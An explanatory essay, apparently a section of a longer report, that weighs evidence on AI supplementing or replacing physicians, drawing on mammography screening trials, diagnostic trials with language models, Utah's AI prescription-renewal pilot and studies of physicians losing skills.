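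Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other physicians, monitor patients and perform procedures. Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, argues that when software takes over one task, physicians spend more time on the rest. Demand for scans has also grown, and caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If AI had cut the reading time per scan by 20% over those years, total reading time would have stayed the same (1.25 × 0.8 = 1).

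However, the employment figures are weak evidence about what AI can do. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. A hospital that let AI read these scans alone would lose the payment even if the AI never made a mistake.

Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reports that about 30% of US radiologists routinely used AI in 2025. One of them, Moriarity, who works in Michigan, said, "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI." In the UK, three-quarters of radiology departments use AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*. The most common use, in 58% of departments, is to find features on scans, which a radiologist must then check. Only 11% use it to draft reports. Of the departments that do, 24% say it reduces their workload,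 the highest share for any use in radiology.

### How AI replaced the second reader in Sweden

The best evidence that AI can take over some of radiologists' work comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI.

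The AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University. The AI therefore supplemented the first radiologist for every woman and replaced the second for most of them.

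Sánchez reports that the number of readings fell by about 44%, both in an early analysis and in a later analysis of the full trial. If every woman's mammogram had been read by one radiologist instead of two, the number would have fallen by 50%. A 44% fall therefore means that roughly 88% of the women had one radiologist and about 12% still had two.

The table combines the final results with the detection rates Sánchez reports from the earlier analysis. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and physicians diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

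| | Two radiologists | AI with one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% less common to 18% more common, so the trial does not show that AI reduces them. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the results rule out an increase that large.

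The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all the cancers that came to light:

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Sensitivity rises when screening finds more cancers, even if just as many women are diagnosed with one later. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would probably have caught some of the other 1.2, and finding those early could save lives. Others may never have caused harm, and treating them would be the overtreatment that Véliz and colleagues describe. Somewhat reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which are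 more often harmless. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

A British study suggests that AI could also replace the second reader elsewhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms. The AI detected 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, with slightly more false alarms. In a simulation, using it as the second reader cut reading time by 32% and increased detection by 17.7%. But when the researchers ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care, they had to adjust its threshold because the new data differed from the old.

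### Physicians, AI, and the two together

A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much of the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this may be why language models have helped physicians less than we would expect from the models' accuracy, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Half of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources, but their scores were hardly better than the other half's. GPT-4 alone did much better than either group.

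Later trials have found larger benefits. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave written cases of kidney disease to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. After giving their own answers, 53 randomly assigned participants saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could revise what they had written. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used a system designed for collaboration. The clinician and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed.

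The table shows these three results and those from the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues. The trials measured performance differently, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| General diagnosis, collaborative system | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
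| Dermatology, model with cited sources | 70.8% | 82.6% | about 88% |

The last figure is an estimate from Chanda and colleagues' results for 192 of their 320 questions. In every row, AI alone did better than physicians who used it, but the difference was not statistically significant for the collaborative system.

In the kidney trial, the main problem was that physicians rejected good advice. In 178 cases, a participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, but participants corrected only 85 of these. They almost never gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Participants who were going to see AI suggestions also did worse on their first answers than the group without AI (25.4% vs. 37.2%). They may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming.

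Physicians often catch mistakes that AI makes, so the two together could in principle do better than either alone. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, the radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines an AI that detects 95% of lung nodules and radiologists who detect 90%. He points out that the radiologists would still find some of the nodules the AI missed.

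Whether this helps depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose an AI reads 95% of scans correctly, a radiologist reads 90% correctly, and their errors are independent.

| Who is right | Of 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| Both | 855 |
| Only the AI | 95 |
| Only the radiologist | 45 |
| Neither | 5 |

If the radiologist always chose the right answer when the two disagreed, the pair would be correct on about 995 scans. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 64% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time. At those rates, the pair would be correct on about 945 scans, five fewer than the AI alone.

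*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* cites an analysis of more than 100 studies, in which people working with AI often did better than people alone but, on average, not better than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

The paper argues that a patient is justified in accepting a diagnosis that a physician made with an AI's help if the physician and the AI are reliable together. The AI's record alone cannot establish their joint reliability, because it doesn't show when physicians reject good advice or follow bad advice.

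A physician and an AI with a good joint record might do better together than either does alone only because both are poor at diagnosis, or the improvement might take too much extra time to be worthwhile. The record may also stop applying when the AI or the physicians change. If an AI were perfect, no pair could beat it, but a physician who always deferred to it would still be part of a reliable process. Patients can therefore use the joint record to decide whether to accept the pair's diagnosis, but deciding whether the physician should be involved also requires the AI's record when working alone.

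### The case for replacement

If more trials confirm that AI alone makes better diagnoses than physicians who use it, a hospital that gives physicians the final say will be knowingly accepting more wrong diagnoses. At the rates in the kidney trial, about 20 more patients per 100 would leave without the right diagnosis on the list. Anyone who prefers a less accurate physician should have to show what patients gain in return, just as London asked of anyone who prefers a less accurate interpretable tool.

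There is evidence that physicians are bad at catching an AI's mistakes, although their ability to do so is the usual argument for keeping them involved. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 main cases, far more often than with a real product, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary practice. Training may not solve the problem. In another trial, physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them bad advice.

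Many patients also cannot see a good physician promptly. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) cites a study in which US outpatients' wait to have their scans interpreted more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States each year. For a patient who would otherwise wait months, an AI can be worth using even if it is not as good as the best specialist.

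The comparison is also likely to become more favourable to AI, because newer models already outperform those tested in the trials. Patients would still need someone to explain a diagnosis and discuss what to do about it, but that person would not have to make the diagnosis.

This is a strong argument for letting AI work alone on tasks where it has a good record with real patients. It is weaker for diagnosis in general, because most of the evidence comes from written cases, where somebody has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and decided what to include. Bentegeac and colleagues say their trial therefore cannot show whether replacing physicians would be justified. They cite a review of clinical studies in which language models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic or the clinicians more experienced.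 Newer models may do better, but that has to be tested with patients whose problems nobody has summarised in advance.

Obuchowicz and colleagues expect AI to supplement physicians rather than replace them over the next five to ten years. Some of their reasons concern AI's limits. For example, it cannot feel a patient's abdomen, and it may fail on patients unlike those in its training data. Other reasons are legal. The law requires physicians to supervise AI and leaves it unclear who is liable when an AI acts alone. The legal reasons help predict what will happen, but they do not show that replacement would be bad for patients, and governments can change the rules.

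AI still depends on physicians for its track record, which is a better reason for caution. Where no definitive test exists, as for most of the conditions in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, only physicians' diagnoses can show whether the AI is right. If AI took over all diagnosis, hospitals would have to pay some physicians to keep making diagnoses without it, or they would gradually lose the ability to check it.

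### Dividing the cases

One response to the poor results of physicians and AI working together is to have them work separately. The computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed this for radiology in 2025. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* describes three versions. In the first, the AI does preparatory work, such as collecting information from the patient's records, before the radiologist reads the scan. In the second, the radiologist goes first and the AI drafts the report. In the third, the hospital divides the cases, giving some to the AI, some to radiologists and the rest to both.

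Dividing the cases is the most radical of these because no human would read some patients' scans. The best design in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also left many cases to the AI alone. Rajpurkar co-founded a company that makes radiology AI and so has a financial interest in the idea.

The Swedish trial used AI scores to divide the cases, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. In Norwegian data, the software version used in Sweden gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. If the AI alone cleared every mammogram with a lower score, it could therefore miss about one in eight of these cancers, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women screened at the Swedish detection rate. A newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of such cancers, which would roughly halve the number missed. A hospital could also let the AI clear only the lowest scores, which would miss fewer cancers but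 save less work.

The AI's own score determines which mammograms a person sees, so if the AI is confidently wrong about an unusual cancer, nobody checks that mammogram. A radiologist could read a random sample of the mammograms the AI clears, but the sample would have to be large. If the AI cleared 10,000 mammograms and missed five cancers, a random sample of 1,000 would contain an average of 0.5 missed cancers.

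### Systems that act without a physician

Some AI systems already work without a physician interpreting each case, as LumineticsCore does for diabetic retinopathy. Utah is testing a more ambitious system, which renews prescriptions. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with the company Doctronic that covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract with safety requirements. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the AI cannot start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must still authorise every request.

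Doctronic had given the state evidence of a good track record. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reports that the AI's treatment plan matched physicians' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, according to the company. But treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should keep taking the same blood pressure pills. The figure also measures agreement with physicians, who may have been wrong.

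The pilot's own results are more relevant and less impressive. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first did not approve, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. This second review could only raise the approval rate, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. The AI did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has begun an independent review.

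After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. This is reassuring, but physicians authorised every renewal, so the record is partly theirs. The numbers are also small. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* describes a plan for physicians to review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. Even if none of these patients came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%.

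In the second phase, Doctronic plans to check 10% of cases, and in the third, random samples. This is closer to how laboratories check their analysers than to how physicians review a diagnosis. It should reveal common errors quickly, but rare ones slowly. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in one renewal per 1,000, a 10% sample of 10,000 renewals would include about one of the ten mistakes. Doctronic also says it can tune the system to approve more requests, but the track record would then come from an earlier version of the system.

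In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the project only after the system was in use. State officials replied that they vet companies' safety plans thoroughly, and they have since set up a joint working group with the board.

### Can physicians who lose their skills still check the AI?

Relying on physicians to catch an AI's mistakes assumes that they will keep the skill to catch them. The best evidence that they might not comes from colonoscopy, where physicians look for bowel growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI that points out adenomas works well. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, physicians using AI found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it.

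Budzyń and colleagues compared how often 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres found adenomas when working without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before to 22.4% of the 648 patients examined without AI in the three months after. The difference was statistically significant and remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

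This was not a randomised trial, so something else might explain the fall. For example, the endoscopists may have used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find among the others. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss is permanent. Sánchez found no other study that directly measured performance without AI after regular use.

Even if the loss is real, patients could still benefit overall. Suppose AI raises the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 14.4 percentage points when physicians use it, and lowers it by 6 points when they do not. Patients would be better off on average if physicians used AI in more than about 30% of colonoscopies. This threshold is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different studies.

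The greater danger is that physicians who use AI may stop noticing what it misses. In one study, ten British breast-screening readers working without an AI's help detected 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but only 39% when they could see its marks. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that a reader may treat an unmarked mammogram as already checked.

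Physicians can safely lose some skills. Few could measure potassium by hand, and this does no harm because laboratories have other ways to check their analysers. Wu points out that radiologists also put less emphasis on some skills for reading ordinary X-rays once CT and MRI arrived. Losing a skill becomes dangerous when the physician who loses it is the main safeguard against the machine's errors. A hospital that relies on its endoscopists to catch the AI's errors should regularly measure how well they do without AI, as Sánchez recommends.

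Trainees may be a harder problem than experienced physicians. Wu argues that people cannot safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong. The Polish endoscopists had learned to find adenomas before they used AI. Someone who trains with it from the start may never learn to find them alone, and a before-and-after study could not detect this because it only measures changes in skills people already have.
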